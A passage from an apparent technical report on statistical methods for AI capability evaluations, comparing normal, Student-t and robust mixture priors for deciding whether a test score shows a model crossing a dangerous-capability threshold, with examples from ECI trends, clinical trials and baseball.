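Internal figures can also mislead, because a success rate can rise when only the mix of tasks has changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing inference code (the software that runs trained models) to 79% for monitoring training runs. If these were the only two types of work and monitoring grew from a fifth of the total to half, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. An evaluator should therefore hold the mix of tasks constant before treating such a rise as confirmation.

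Harder tests are the last option to try because they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics in 2024, and that costs have grown since. But harder tests can settle questions that a saturated test cannot, as ExploitBench and ExploitGym did for Mythos Preview. They also need a realistic maximum score. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks.

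The steps may reveal faults in both the forecast and the test. For example, Mythos Preview may have memorised some programming solutions and also made a real advance in exploit development. If a fault in the test is still plausible but unproven after the checks, the evaluator can allow for it by using a heavy-tailed distribution for the test error.

### Looking for faults only in surprising results

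Evaluators tend to examine surprising results closely and accept those that match the forecast. They have good reason for the extra scrutiny. Suppose every model in the running example follows the trend, but one test in ten inflates the score by 5 points. Those faulty tests would account for about 55% of the flags in a one-sided check.

An evaluator who investigates only flagged results will miss most errors that make a dangerous model look safe, while correcting most errors in the other direction. The check will flag a result about 95% of the time if the test adds 5 points to the score of a model whose true capability is 3, but only about 20% of the time if the test subtracts 5 points from the score of a model whose true capability is 8.

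A result that matches the trend can also be compatible with a model well ahead of it. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and described the model as a low-risk, on-trend improvement. The top of that range is more than twice the estimate, so the result was also compatible with a model more than one doubling ahead. METR had earlier judged dangerous levels of research automation very unlikely "without a dramatic trend-break", and it extended its outlook by six months on the same condition, so failing to detect a break is the most serious error for this kind of conclusion.

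METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was a reasonable use of a prior, and METR stated it openly. But because the conclusion relied on the trend, it cannot also be evidence that the trend held. Recording GPT-5.6 Sol as another model on trend would make the next forecast look better supported than it is.

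Evaluators can reduce this bias by choosing the checks before they see the score, including how many transcripts to read, and applying them to every model near a threshold. If that takes too much work, they can fully examine a random sample of the unsurprising results. They can also use the faults they find there to estimate how often the test understates capability, which they could not do from flagged results alone.

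## Heavy-tailed priors

Some conflicts remain unexplained after every feasible check, and the evaluator still has to report a crossing probability. With a heavy-tailed prior, the forecast automatically has less influence on that probability when the test result is surprising. The prior's density falls off slowly far from its centre, so values a long way from the forecast are unlikely but not ruled out. The evaluator chooses the prior before the test and needs no special rule for conflicts.

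### Why the tails settle a conflict

When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean stays a fixed fraction of the way between forecast and result, however wide the gap. To see why, write the test result as true capability plus an error e, so that θ = y − e. Bayes' rule then gives

p(e | y) ∝ p(y − e) × f(e)

where p is the prior density and f is the density of the test error. Dividing by the constant p(y) leaves the shape unchanged and produces the ratio

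p(y − e) / p(y)

This ratio measures how strongly the prior favours the test having overstated capability by e over it having been exactly right. In the running example, if the result is 8 and the overstatement is 3 points, the normal prior favours a true capability of 5 over one of 8 by a factor of 131. For a result of 20 and the same overstatement, the factor is about a million. The thin tail therefore favours overstatement more strongly the further the result is from the prior mean.

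Student's t distribution has a similar bell shape, but its tails fall as a power of the distance:

p(θ) ∝ (1 + (θ − m)² / (νs²))^(−(ν + 1)/2)

Here m is the centre, s is the scale, and ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. At ν = 1 the curve is the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. As ν grows, the tails approach those of the normal distribution. With ν = 3 and s = 2, the factor of 131 becomes 4.2, and the factor of a million becomes 1.9.

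The posterior moves all the way to the data if the prior meets two conditions as the gap grows. Its tail must be so flat that a shift of any fixed size hardly changes its height, and it must be heavier than the tail of the test error. In symbols, as y → ∞,

p(y − e) / p(y) → 1 for every fixed e, and f(y) / p(y) → 0

Under the first condition, the ratio drops out and leaves f(e), which is what a flat prior would give. Under the second, as the gap grows, it becomes less plausible that the model is on trend and the test is wrong by the whole gap. The full theorems add some technical requirements. If the test error has the heavier tail instead, the same argument applies in reverse, and the posterior returns to the forecast.

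Philippe Gagnon's *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and its first analysis to Dennis Lindley in 1968. Dawid (1973) began the formal theory by studying what happens to posterior expectations when an observation is very large, and Hill (1974) and O'Hagan (1979) developed it further. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed the theory in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They gave results for cases ranging from one observation of one unknown quantity to models with many unknown centres and scales, but warned that the theory did not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use. Comparing one test score with one forecast is the simplest case. An index such as the ECI is much more complicated because it estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so an evaluator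 should check by simulation how a heavy-tailed prior behaves in such an index.

### Roberto Clemente's batting average

Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, revisit a classic data set of 18 batters from the 1970 baseball season. The task is to use each player's first 45 turns at bat to predict his batting average for the rest of the season, whose results are known. Using each player's early average as the prediction gives 3.5 times the squared error of a method that pulls the averages towards the group mean with a normal prior.

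Roberto Clemente, one of the best hitters of his time, started with a batting average of 0.400. The group mean was 0.265, and the normal prior pulled his prediction down to 0.290, but he finished with 0.346. The normal prior moves every player's prediction toward the mean by the same proportion of his distance from it, however exceptional he is. A Cauchy prior with the same centre and quartiles predicted 0.314 for Clemente and reduced the squared error over all 18 players by 5%.

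The improvement is modest and did not extend to every player. Frank Howard began at 0.356 and finished at 0.276. The normal prior predicted 0.282 for him, which was closer than the Cauchy's 0.291, because his early results owed more to luck. Two standard criteria for comparing models also slightly favoured the normal prior. Most players were close to the mean, where the two priors behave alike, so the data contained little information about which tail was right.

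Pericchi and Perez also tried a double exponential prior, whose tails lie between the normal's and the Cauchy's. Far from the centre, its ratio p(y − e)/p(y) approaches a constant that is usually not 1, so its pull on an exceptional result levels off but does not fall to zero. With this prior, the prediction for Clemente was 0.304.

### The running example with a Student-t prior

Suppose the evaluator replaces the normal trend prior with a Student-t prior that has 3 degrees of freedom, the same centre of 0 and a scale of 2. For a test result of 8, the posterior mean rises from 4 to about 6.1, and the crossing probability rises from 0.24 to 0.69. These figures have no simple formula, but a computer can find them by multiplying the prior by the likelihood on a fine grid of capability values.

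The prior now pulls hardest at moderate distances. It lowers the estimate by at most about 2 points, for results of 6 to 7, and by less for results beyond that. For large gaps the pull is roughly

(ν + 1)σ² / (y − m)

where σ is the test's standard error. At a result of 20 this comes to 0.8 points, whereas the normal prior would pull the estimate down by 10.

The Student-t prior in this comparison is wider than the normal as well as heavier-tailed, with a standard deviation of 3.46 instead of 2. One way to isolate the effect of the tails is to match quartiles, as Pericchi and Perez did, so that both priors put half their probability in the same central range. This reduces the Student-t's scale to 1.76, and the crossing probability for a result of 8 is then 0.65. The stricter option of matching standard deviations reduces the scale to 1.15, which makes the centre of the prior much narrower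 than the normal's, but the crossing probability is still 0.55.

A normal prior can also remove the masking at this score if it is wide enough. With a standard deviation of 3.46, it gives a crossing probability of 0.72. The heavy tail's advantage appears at other scores. Each cell in the table gives the posterior mean, with the crossing probability in brackets.

| Test result | Normal, SD 2 | Normal, SD 3.46 | Student-t, SD 3.46 |
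|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (0.0007) | 0.75 (0.007) | 0.5 (0.003) |
| 3 | 1.5 (0.007) | 2.25 (0.06) | 1.7 (0.03) |
| 5 | 2.5 (0.04) | 3.75 (0.24) | 3.1 (0.15) |
| 8 | 4 (0.24) | 6 (0.72) | 6.1 (0.69) |
| 12 | 6 (0.76) | 9 (0.99) | 10.6 (0.996) |

The Student-t prior gives estimates close to those from the original trend prior when results are ordinary, and close to the test result when they are extreme. The wide normal prior always moves the estimate a quarter of the way from the test result toward the trend prediction, whether the result is 1 or 12. If new models follow the original trend prior, the typical error of the estimate is 1.41 points with that prior, about 1.46 with the Student-t prior and 1.58 with the wide normal prior. Making the tails heavier therefore protects against trend breaks with less loss of accuracy than widening the whole curve.

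### A heavy tail on the test error

Tests can fail badly too, through leaked answers or broken scoring, so an evaluator might use a heavy-tailed distribution for the test error and keep the prior normal. The result of 8 then looks like a probable test failure. With a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 2, the posterior mean falls to 1.9 and the crossing probability to 0.07. The crossing probability was 0.69 when the prior had the heavy tail instead, with the same forecast, result and scales.

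A higher score can make the AI model look safer. If the test returns 12 instead of 8, the crossing probability falls from 0.07 to 0.045 because the calculation assigns a higher probability to a test error. A developer that requires safeguards when the crossing probability exceeds 5% would impose them after a score of 8 but not after a score of 12. That could be reasonable if the evaluator knows that wildly inflated scores are common and large jumps in capability are rare. Without such knowledge, it is a dangerous default because the calculation would treat a real jump large enough to matter as a probable test error. The choice between the two statistical models should be based on transcripts, fresh items and the other checks on the test.

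### When both tails are heavy

An evaluator who doubts the trend and the test equally can give both heavy tails. If each has 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2, the posterior for a result of 8 is symmetric around 4, and the crossing probability is 0.40. The mean is the same as in the purely normal calculation, but the standard deviation is 3.2 instead of 1.41, which reflects the disagreement between the trend and the test.

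For a wide enough gap, the posterior has two peaks, one near the forecast and one near the result. With equal degrees of freedom and equal scales, this happens when

|y − m| > 2s√ν

which is 6.9 points here. At a result of 8 the peaks are at 2 and 6, with a dip between them so shallow that a graph would barely show it. At a result of 12 they have moved to about 1.1 and 10.9, and the density halfway between them is only 56% of its height at the peaks. The posterior mean of 6 is then a poor summary, because the evidence points to a model near the trend or one far above it and makes the values in between less likely.

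When the prior and the test have equally heavy tails, the crossing probability stays close to one half even at more extreme scores. At a result of 12 it is 0.55, although the test alone would put it at about 0.98. It will move decisively only when the evaluator learns something new about the trend or the test. If the tails are unequal, the posterior eventually follows the source with the lighter one. An evaluator who picks 3 degrees of freedom for the prior and 7 for the test has therefore already decided, perhaps without noticing, to believe the test in an extreme conflict.

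### Where a heavy tail comes from

A sceptic could suspect that the evaluator chose a heavy-tailed prior to get an alarming answer. But ordinary regression already produces one. When a line is fitted to earlier models, the forecast error for a new model would be normal if the evaluator knew the true scatter around the line. The evaluator only has an estimate of it, based on n models. Two pieces of information go into the height and slope of the line, which leaves n − 2 for the scatter. Averaging over the values the true scatter might have means mixing narrow and wide normal curves, and with the usual noninformative prior on the line and its scatter, the mixture is exactly a Student-t distribution:

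(new score − forecast) / SE ~ t with n − 2 degrees of freedom

The wide curves in the mixture supply the heavy tail, because the scatter might be larger than the few earlier models suggest.

The effect is large when there are few models. The line through the five ECI records before o1-mini has 3 degrees of freedom, and o1-mini scored 7.4 points above its forecast, nearly five standard errors. Under the Student-t forecast, a gap at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 1.7%. Under a normal curve with the same standard error, the probability would be about one in a million. An evaluator using the normal curve would have been far more confident in the old trend than five data points justify.

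A regression on the thirteen reasoning models that later set ECI records would have 11 degrees of freedom. With that many degrees of freedom and a scale of 2, the crossing probability for a result of 8 in the running example is 0.44. Keeping the regression's distribution, instead of replacing it with a normal curve for convenience, therefore removes much of the masking.

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how medical statisticians can build a prior from earlier clinical trials. The method estimates how much results vary between trials and uses that variation to predict the result of the next one. Such priors typically have heavy tails, and the posterior essentially discards them when they conflict with the new data. Simplifying the prior can easily remove this advantage. For one trial of an arthritis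 drug, statisticians summarised eight earlier trials with 533 patients as a single beta distribution, which has light tails, so the posterior will always be a compromise between the old trials and the new data.

Setting the degrees of freedom to n − 2 accounts only for uncertainty about the scatter and still assumes that the trend continues. After thirty models, the tail would be almost normal, even if all thirty came from one smooth period that gave no information about how often trends break. An evaluator should therefore treat n − 2 as an upper limit and use fewer degrees of freedom if breaks seem likely.

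The test's standard error is often an estimate too. If it is estimated from the variation between k independent families of tasks, the test's error follows a t distribution with roughly k − 1 degrees of freedom. With dozens of families, this distribution has lighter tails than that of a forecast based on a dozen models, which favours the test result when the two conflict strongly. The standard error reflects only chance variation between tasks, so it does not account for a leak that raises every score.

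### What a heavy tail costs

Past data provide little guidance on how heavy to make the tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, observe that prior information can be substantial about a distribution's centre and scale but is very weak about its tails, which matter most in a conflict. After a simulation study, Gagnon recommends 4 degrees of freedom as a good balance between resembling the normal curve and resolving conflicts. In the running example, the crossing probability is 0.64 with 4 degrees of freedom, 0.69 with 3 and 0.44 with 11. An evaluator should fix the degrees of freedom before the test and report the result for at least one other choice.

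A heavy-tailed prior also does less to reduce the effect of noise. Under the 5% rule, the Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom lowers the score that triggers safeguards from about 5.4 to 3.7. For a model whose true capability is 1, the chance that noise triggers them rises from 1.5% to 9%, compared with 36% under a flat prior. But a model at 6, one point above the threshold, triggers them 88% of the time instead of 63%. For a dangerous capability, this better detection will usually justify the extra false alarms.

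A heavy-tailed prior gives way to strong conflicting evidence, which a noisy test cannot provide. If the standard error in the example is 6 instead of 2, the Student-t prior raises the crossing probability for a result of 8 only from 0.01 to 0.09, while the test alone gives 0.69.

A heavy tail also doesn't correct for a prior that is far too narrow. Gagnon distinguishes a forecast that is badly misplaced from one that is less badly misplaced but much too confident. A Student-t prior handles the first reasonably well but fails on the second, because it concentrates around a single point as its scale shrinks. In the running example, reducing the scale from 2 to 0.5 cuts the crossing probability from 0.69 to about 0.33, even though the result is now sixteen scale units from the forecast instead of four. An evaluator could make the prior too narrow by using only the standard error of the trend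 line and leaving out the scatter of individual models.

Gagnon studied these problems in regression, where the prior might be on the slope of a line. For example, an evaluator could expect ECI scores to rise by 6 points a year, as they did before reasoning models, when the newer data show 14. The data would override a Student-t prior on the slope, but only partially if the evaluator also has to estimate the scatter σ and has scaled the prior by it. As the conflict grows, the rejected prior still multiplies the posterior by σ^ν, which makes the estimated scatter too large. The effect was small in simulations with 100 observations, but it grows as the sample shrinks, so it would be more noticeable with a dozen AI models.

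Heavier tails can remove that trace. One option in the paper is the log-Pareto-tailed normal, which matches the normal curve exactly over its central 95% and then falls roughly in proportion to

1 / (|z| (log |z|)^k)

where z is the distance from the centre in scale units and k is set so that the total probability is one. In the limit, the posterior discards this prior completely if its centre is wrong. Only a prior with constant tails, which never fall to zero, also copes with extreme overconfidence. Such a prior has infinite total area, so it works only when there are enough data to produce a proper posterior.

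These alternatives still respond slowly to moderate conflict, which is the hardest problem. For a result of 6, the test alone gives a crossing probability of 0.69, but the Student-t prior reduces it to 0.29. The prior's pull is strongest here, and with a threshold at 5, this is also where the evaluator most needs a clear answer. Gagnon finds that the priors most similar to the normal curve have the largest influence in this range, so priors that are more accurate on ordinary results respond more slowly to moderate surprises. Weber and colleagues suggest that adding a separate, weakly informative component to the prior can make it react faster.

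## Robust mixture priors

A robust mixture prior is a weighted sum of the trend prior and a much wider distribution:

p(θ) = (1 − w) × p_trend(θ) + w × p_wide(θ)

The wide component describes how capable a new model might be if the trend no longer applies. Weber and colleagues interpret w as the prior probability that the earlier information is irrelevant to the new case, which in capability testing means that the trend fails for the next model.

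The method is best known from clinical trials that borrow from earlier studies. If those studies show how patients fare on a placebo, a new trial can give the placebo to fewer people. In the arthritis trial that borrowed from eight earlier ones, 24 patients received the drug and 6 the placebo. Borrowing is misleading when the new patients differ from the old ones. In *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (2014), Heinz Schmidli and colleagues therefore proposed adding a wide component to the prior. In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025), Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues trace the idea to a 1997 engineering paper on testing car electronics with smaller samples. Many papers attach the weight to the informative component, but here w is always the weight on the wide one.

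### How the weights respond to a result

Each component predicts the test result in advance, and the component that predicted it better gains weight. If f_trend(y) and f_wide(y) are the heights of the two prior predictive distributions at the observed result, the wide component's new weight is

w′ = w f_wide(y) / (w f_wide(y) + (1 − w) f_trend(y))

With a single prior, the predictive height cancels out of Bayes' rule. In a mixture the two heights differ, so they don't cancel.

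Suppose the wide component in the running example is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and its weight w is 0.1. Adding the test's variance to each component's variance gives predictive standard deviations of √8 = 2.8 for the trend and √104 = 10.2 for the wide component. At a result of 8, the predictive densities are 0.0026 for the trend and 0.0288 for the wide component, a ratio of about 11. This moves the odds in favor of the wide component from 1:9 to 1.24:1, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.55.

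Within each component, the update is the ordinary one. The trend component has a posterior mean of 4 and a crossing probability of 0.24, while the wide component has a posterior mean of 7.7 and a crossing probability of 0.92. The overall crossing probability is their weighted average:

0.45 × 0.24 + 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.61

| Test result | New weight of wide component | Posterior mean | Posterior SD | Crossing probability | Crossing probability, trend prior alone |
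|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

The mixture behaves almost like the trend prior when results are ordinary, but the trend has almost no influence when they are extreme. For results in between, the posterior widens, so the reported uncertainty reflects the conflict. The weight w′ is also worth reporting because it shows how far the result has undermined the forecast.

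The starting weight w matters most when the conflict is moderately strong. For a result of 8, the crossing probability is 0.31 with w = 0.01, 0.49 with w = 0.05 and 0.86 with w = 0.5. A small w can also give the posterior two peaks. With w = 0.01 and a result of 10, the peaks are near 5 and 9.5, and the mean of 7.2 falls in the dip between them. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues regard strongly separated peaks as a sign that the conflict is unresolved (*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, 2024). An evaluator should then report both peaks, because no single estimate describes the evidence well.

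The effect is much larger in the cyber-range example, where the invented prior of Beta(2, 38) outweighed six successes in ten attempts. That prior gave exactly six successes a probability of about 0.00009. A flat prior on the completion rate gives every count from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11, or 0.09, which is about a thousand times higher. Adding a flat component with weight 0.1 raises the crossing probability from 0.05 to 0.98, and even a weight of 0.001 would raise it to 0.53. For the earlier checkpoint's three successes in ten, the crossing probability is 0.25 with a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.003 from the trend prior and 0.71 from a flat prior.

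### How wide the wide component should be

The masking returns if an evaluator makes the second component extremely wide in order to assume as little as possible. With w still at 0.1 and a result of 8, the crossing probability changes as follows.

| SD of wide component | New weight of wide component | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
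| 100 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Statisticians call this effect Lindley's paradox. A distribution with a standard deviation of 100 gives very little probability to any particular result, including 8. It therefore predicts 8 only slightly better than the trend prior does, even though 8 is far out in the trend prior's tail. As the standard deviation grows without bound, the wide component's weight falls to zero and the answer returns to the trend prior's 0.24.

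For rates, the same thing happens with a beta distribution whose two parameters are close to zero. It puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%, even though it looks uninformative. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) component gives six successes in ten attempts a probability of 0.2%, compared with 9% for the flat prior.

In medicine, the wide component of a robust mixture prior is usually a unit-information prior, which contains as much information as one observation. This default is awkward for capability tests because its width depends on how much individual task scores vary, which does not indicate how far a model might jump above the trend. For example, a test of 25 tasks whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a test of 100 tasks whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 both have a standard error of 2, but the default would make the wide component twice as wide for the longer test.

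Ratta and colleagues argue that the paradox comes from fixing the weight while changing the width. Their analysis shows that very wide components work if the evaluator chooses the two together. If R is the wide component's predictive standard deviation divided by the trend's, the weights respond to new data in nearly the same way as long as this product stays constant:

((1 − w) / w) × R

The paper's formula divides by R, but its worked figures multiply by it. In the running example, a component with a standard deviation of 100 needs a starting weight of about 0.45 to reach the same new weight, 0.55, after a result of 8. The crossing probability is then 0.62, almost the same as with the narrower component.

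They tested this on a simulated drug trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and a prior worth 100 more controls. With a practically infinite variance and a fixed weight, the analysis kept relying on the old data however badly they conflicted with the new data. When the weight changed with the variance, all seven pairs of weight and variance had a maximum false-positive rate of about 17% over the plausible range of conflict. Under an implausibly large conflict, the rate was 99% with the unit-information component and 6% with the widest component, because the narrower unit-information component pulled the estimate towards the old data.

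These results make the width a technical choice, but they also change the meaning of w, so a weight of 0.45 on a component with a standard deviation of 100 does not mean that trends break almost half the time. For capability trends, it seems better for w to represent how often trends break and for the width to represent how far models land from the forecast when they do. A standard deviation of 100 would then describe breaks that typically exceed 60 points, or more than four years of progress at 14 points a year. The breaks on record, such as 7.4 points for o1-mini and 5.8 for Claude Mythos Preview, are far smaller. A standard deviation of 10 implies that half of all breaks exceed 6.7 points, which fits these cases much better.

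The centre and shape of the wide component matter too. Weru and colleagues found that centring a normal wide component on the old data can make errors grow without limit in extreme conflicts, because it keeps pulling the estimate back. They suggest a heavy-tailed wide component instead. In the running example the pull is only 4% of the gap, so this makes little difference.

The assumed direction of a break has a larger effect. A wide component centred on the forecast puts half its probability below it, so w = 0.1 allows only a 5% chance of an upward break. An evaluator who thinks breaks are nearly always upward can restrict the wide component to values above the forecast. For a result of 8, this raises the crossing probability from 0.61 to 0.72.

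### What the protection costs

Suppose a developer flags a model for stronger safeguards when the crossing probability exceeds 0.1, a low cut-off that makes sense if missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The table compares three priors under this rule, with w = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 for the wide component. On-trend models have true capabilities distributed around the forecast according to the trend prior.

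| | Normal trend prior | Robust mixture | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers a flag | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| On-trend models flagged | 1.2% | 3.4% | 19% |
| Models truly at 6 flagged | 43% | 66% | 96% |
| Models truly at 8 flagged | 79% | 92% | 99.7% |

The mixture would flag about one in thirty on-trend models, and the flat prior about six in thirty. In return, the mixture catches two thirds of the models one point above the threshold, while the normal prior catches less than half. A developer that finds missing the other third unacceptable can raise w. With w = 0.2, the rule flags 5% of on-trend models and 75% of those at 6.

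The mixture does not always respond more strongly to the data than a single heavy-tailed prior. For a result of 6, the mixture with w = 0.1 gives a crossing probability of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom. It needs w = 0.2 to reach roughly the same probability. For a result of 12, the mixture follows the data more closely, with a posterior mean of 11.5 compared with 10.6 for the Student-t. The mixture's practical advantage is that w is easier to choose than degrees of freedom, because an evaluator can relate it to how often trends break.

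### Counting past breaks

Past models can be used to estimate w, but the estimate depends on what counts as a break. Epoch AI's table marks 23 models that set a record on the ECI. When reasoning and non-reasoning models have separate trend lines, each of the 23 lies inside the 90% prediction band of its own line. The only break is then the move from one line to the other, which is one break among the 22 models after GPT-4, or about 5%.

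A fairer count would forecast each new record from a straight line through the earlier record-holders of either kind, since nobody could have drawn those two lines in advance. Starting with o1-mini, the table allows thirteen such forecasts. Only o1-mini falls outside its 95% prediction interval, a rate of 8%. With 90% intervals, o1 does too, which raises the rate to 15%, although both surprises came from the arrival of reasoning models. Later models had little chance of counting as breaks because the jump had increased the scatter around the line so much that the 90% interval for the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended 11 points in each direction.

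Other definitions give far more extreme rates. An evaluator who kept using the non-reasoning line would count twelve breaks among the 23 records, because every reasoning model from o1 onwards lies above that line's band. Including the more than one hundred releases in the table that set no record would lower the rate to below 1%. The choice between a company's trend and the industry's also matters, as it did for Mythos Preview.

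The count is also very small. One break in thirteen forecasts gives an exact 95% interval of 0.2% to 36% for the true rate. A weight of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable round number, but 0.05 and 0.2 are about as easy to defend. For a result of 8, those two weights give crossing probabilities of 0.49 and 0.74.

An evaluator might express this uncertainty by giving w a probability distribution. Weru and colleagues cite a proof that the result is the same as with w fixed at the distribution's mean. For example, updating a flat prior on the break rate with one break in thirteen gives a mean of 2/15, or about 0.13. Using that mean as w gives a crossing probability of 0.67 for a result of 8.

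People will disagree about w, so it helps to report the value at which the decision would change. Readers can then apply their own view of the break rate without repeating the analysis. Weru and colleagues recommend this kind of tipping-point analysis to help choose the weight in a trial. In the running example, a result of 8 makes a crossing more likely than not if w is above about 0.05. A result of exactly 5 triggers a flag under the 0.1 rule if w is above about 0.13, so anyone who thinks trends break for at least one model in seven should flag it.

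### Asking experts

An evaluator can also ask experts directly how likely the trend is to hold for the next model. Ratta and colleagues argue that this probability is hard to use alone as the mixture weight, because a weight's effect depends on the width of the component that isn't based on the trend. They would instead ask experts which result would leave them undecided about whether the old information still applies, and calculate the weight from that result.

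Suppose an expert in the running example gives 6 as the point of indecision. The corresponding w is 0.31 if the wide component has a standard deviation of 10, 0.79 if it is 100 and 0.97 if it is 1,000. With these weights, the crossing probabilities for a result of 8 are 0.80, 0.83 and 0.83, so the width hardly matters once w is chosen this way. An evaluator can also use the same question to check a weight chosen another way. With w = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10, the point of indecision is 7.8, so an evaluator who would already doubt the trend at 6 should use a larger weight.

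*Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) makes the related complaint that the starting weight doesn't directly measure how much the analysis finally borrows. With w = 0.1, the trend component keeps 97% of the weight after a result of 1 but only 45% after a result of 8. The paper proposes a method that explicitly caps the influence of the old data. In a threshold assessment, such a cap would limit how far a developer's forecast could lower the crossing probability.

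Regulators' limits on error rates can also force designers to choose a weight that doesn't match experts' beliefs. Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, discuss a trial in China meant to confirm the results of a global study that had included no Chinese patients. The scientific case favoured giving the global results a large weight, but to keep the false-positive rate at 20%, the designers had to reduce it to 0.3, as if they thought the drug would probably work differently in China. A developer that tunes w to reach a target false-alarm rate should likewise present w as a setting of the alarm, not as a belief about the trend.

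### Letting the data set the weight

Several methods calculate the starting weight from the new data. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, simulate data from the informative prior and use their distance from the real data, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the weight of the diffuse component. A more recent method is the self-adapting mixture, or SAM, which *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) applies to trials with several groups of patients. As *WOW* (2025) explains, SAM sets the weight using a difference that the analyst considers important in practice. In capability testing, a natural choice for this difference would be the distance from the forecast to the threshold.

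The standard objection is that these methods use the data twice, once to build the prior and again to update it. In the running example, a result of 8 raises the wide component's weight from 0.1 to 0.55. If the evaluator then used 0.55 as the starting weight and updated on the same result again, the weight would rise to 0.93 and the crossing probability from 0.61 to 0.87, with no new evidence. After an ordinary result, a second update would instead make the evaluator more confident in the trend than the evidence justifies.

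Egidi and colleagues accept that setting the mixture weight from the data departs from strict Bayesian principles, but offer two defences. One, which they take from Andrew Gelman, is that a data-dependent prior approximates a larger model in which the weight is unknown and has its own prior. The data-based value is then a convenient estimate of the weight. This defence works best when there are many observations to estimate the weight from, because a single test score provides little information about how often trends break.

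The other defence, due to Darnieder (2011), corrects the calculation. If the prior depends on a summary T(y) of the data, the analyst divides the likelihood by the probability of that summary:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ | T(y)) / p(T(y) | θ)

This correction removes the information already used in the prior. It is sound, but it helps little when there is only one test score. If the summary is the score itself, the two likelihood terms cancel, leaving no information to update the prior.

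Many statisticians accept data-driven weights anyway if they perform well in repeated use. *From priors to performance* (2026) classes SAM as an empirical Bayes method, meaning one that estimates part of the prior from the data, and such methods often have good error rates. But the results for SAM are mixed. In the simulations of *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024), SAM detected real effects more often than the paper's own method when the old and new control groups matched, but its estimates were further off when the groups differed. *WOW* also gives an example in which adaptive weights still borrow too much in a conflict, which would again cause masking in a threshold decision.

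A weight fixed before the test seems the better choice for capability assessments. The ordinary update already reweights the components according to the data, and it uses the result only once. Fixing the weight in advance also leaves a developer less room to choose a formula after seeing which one gives a convenient answer.

### Adding a component for a faulty test

The two-component mixture assumes that the test measures capability accurately. If leaked answers inflate a score to 8, the weight of the wide component rises just as it would after a real jump in capability. Studies of these priors in clinical trials mostly focus on whether earlier patients resemble new ones and take the new measurements at face value, which evaluators of AI models often can't do.

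A third component can represent a faulty test. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.8 to an on-trend model with a sound test, 0.1 to a trend break with a sound test, and 0.1 to an on-trend model with a faulty test. A fault adds error with a standard deviation of 10. After a result of 8, the three probabilities become 0.27, 0.37 and 0.37, and the crossing probability is 0.40 instead of 0.61.

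The score makes both a break and a fault more likely, but it barely changes the odds between them, because a score of 8 is about equally likely under either. If transcripts with no sign of cheating or leaked answers are five times as likely when the test is sound, finding such transcripts cuts the probability of a fault to 0.10 and raises the crossing probability to 0.57. Signs of a fault in the transcripts would instead move the estimate back towards the trend. The evaluator has to set the probability of a fault before seeing the score, because otherwise a developer could dismiss any alarming result by deciding afterwards that the test was probably broken.

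## Expectations and evidence in threshold decisions

Once an evaluator has calculated a crossing probability, someone has to decide whether to strengthen the safeguards. Suppose the test result in the running example is 6, one point above the threshold. The crossing probability is 0.08 with the normal trend prior, 0.19 with the robust mixture and 0.69 from the test alone. A developer that strengthens safeguards when the probability reaches 0.1 would do so under the mixture but not under the normal prior, so whoever chooses the prior here also makes the decision. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a forecast should ever make a developer less cautious than the test result alone would.

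### The argument for using the trend

The usual argument for combining the trend forecast with the test result resembles the one for borrowing data from earlier clinical trials. Tests are noisy, trends have predicted most new models well, and needless safeguards have drawbacks. An evaluator who ignores the trend discards useful information and raises avoidable false alarms.

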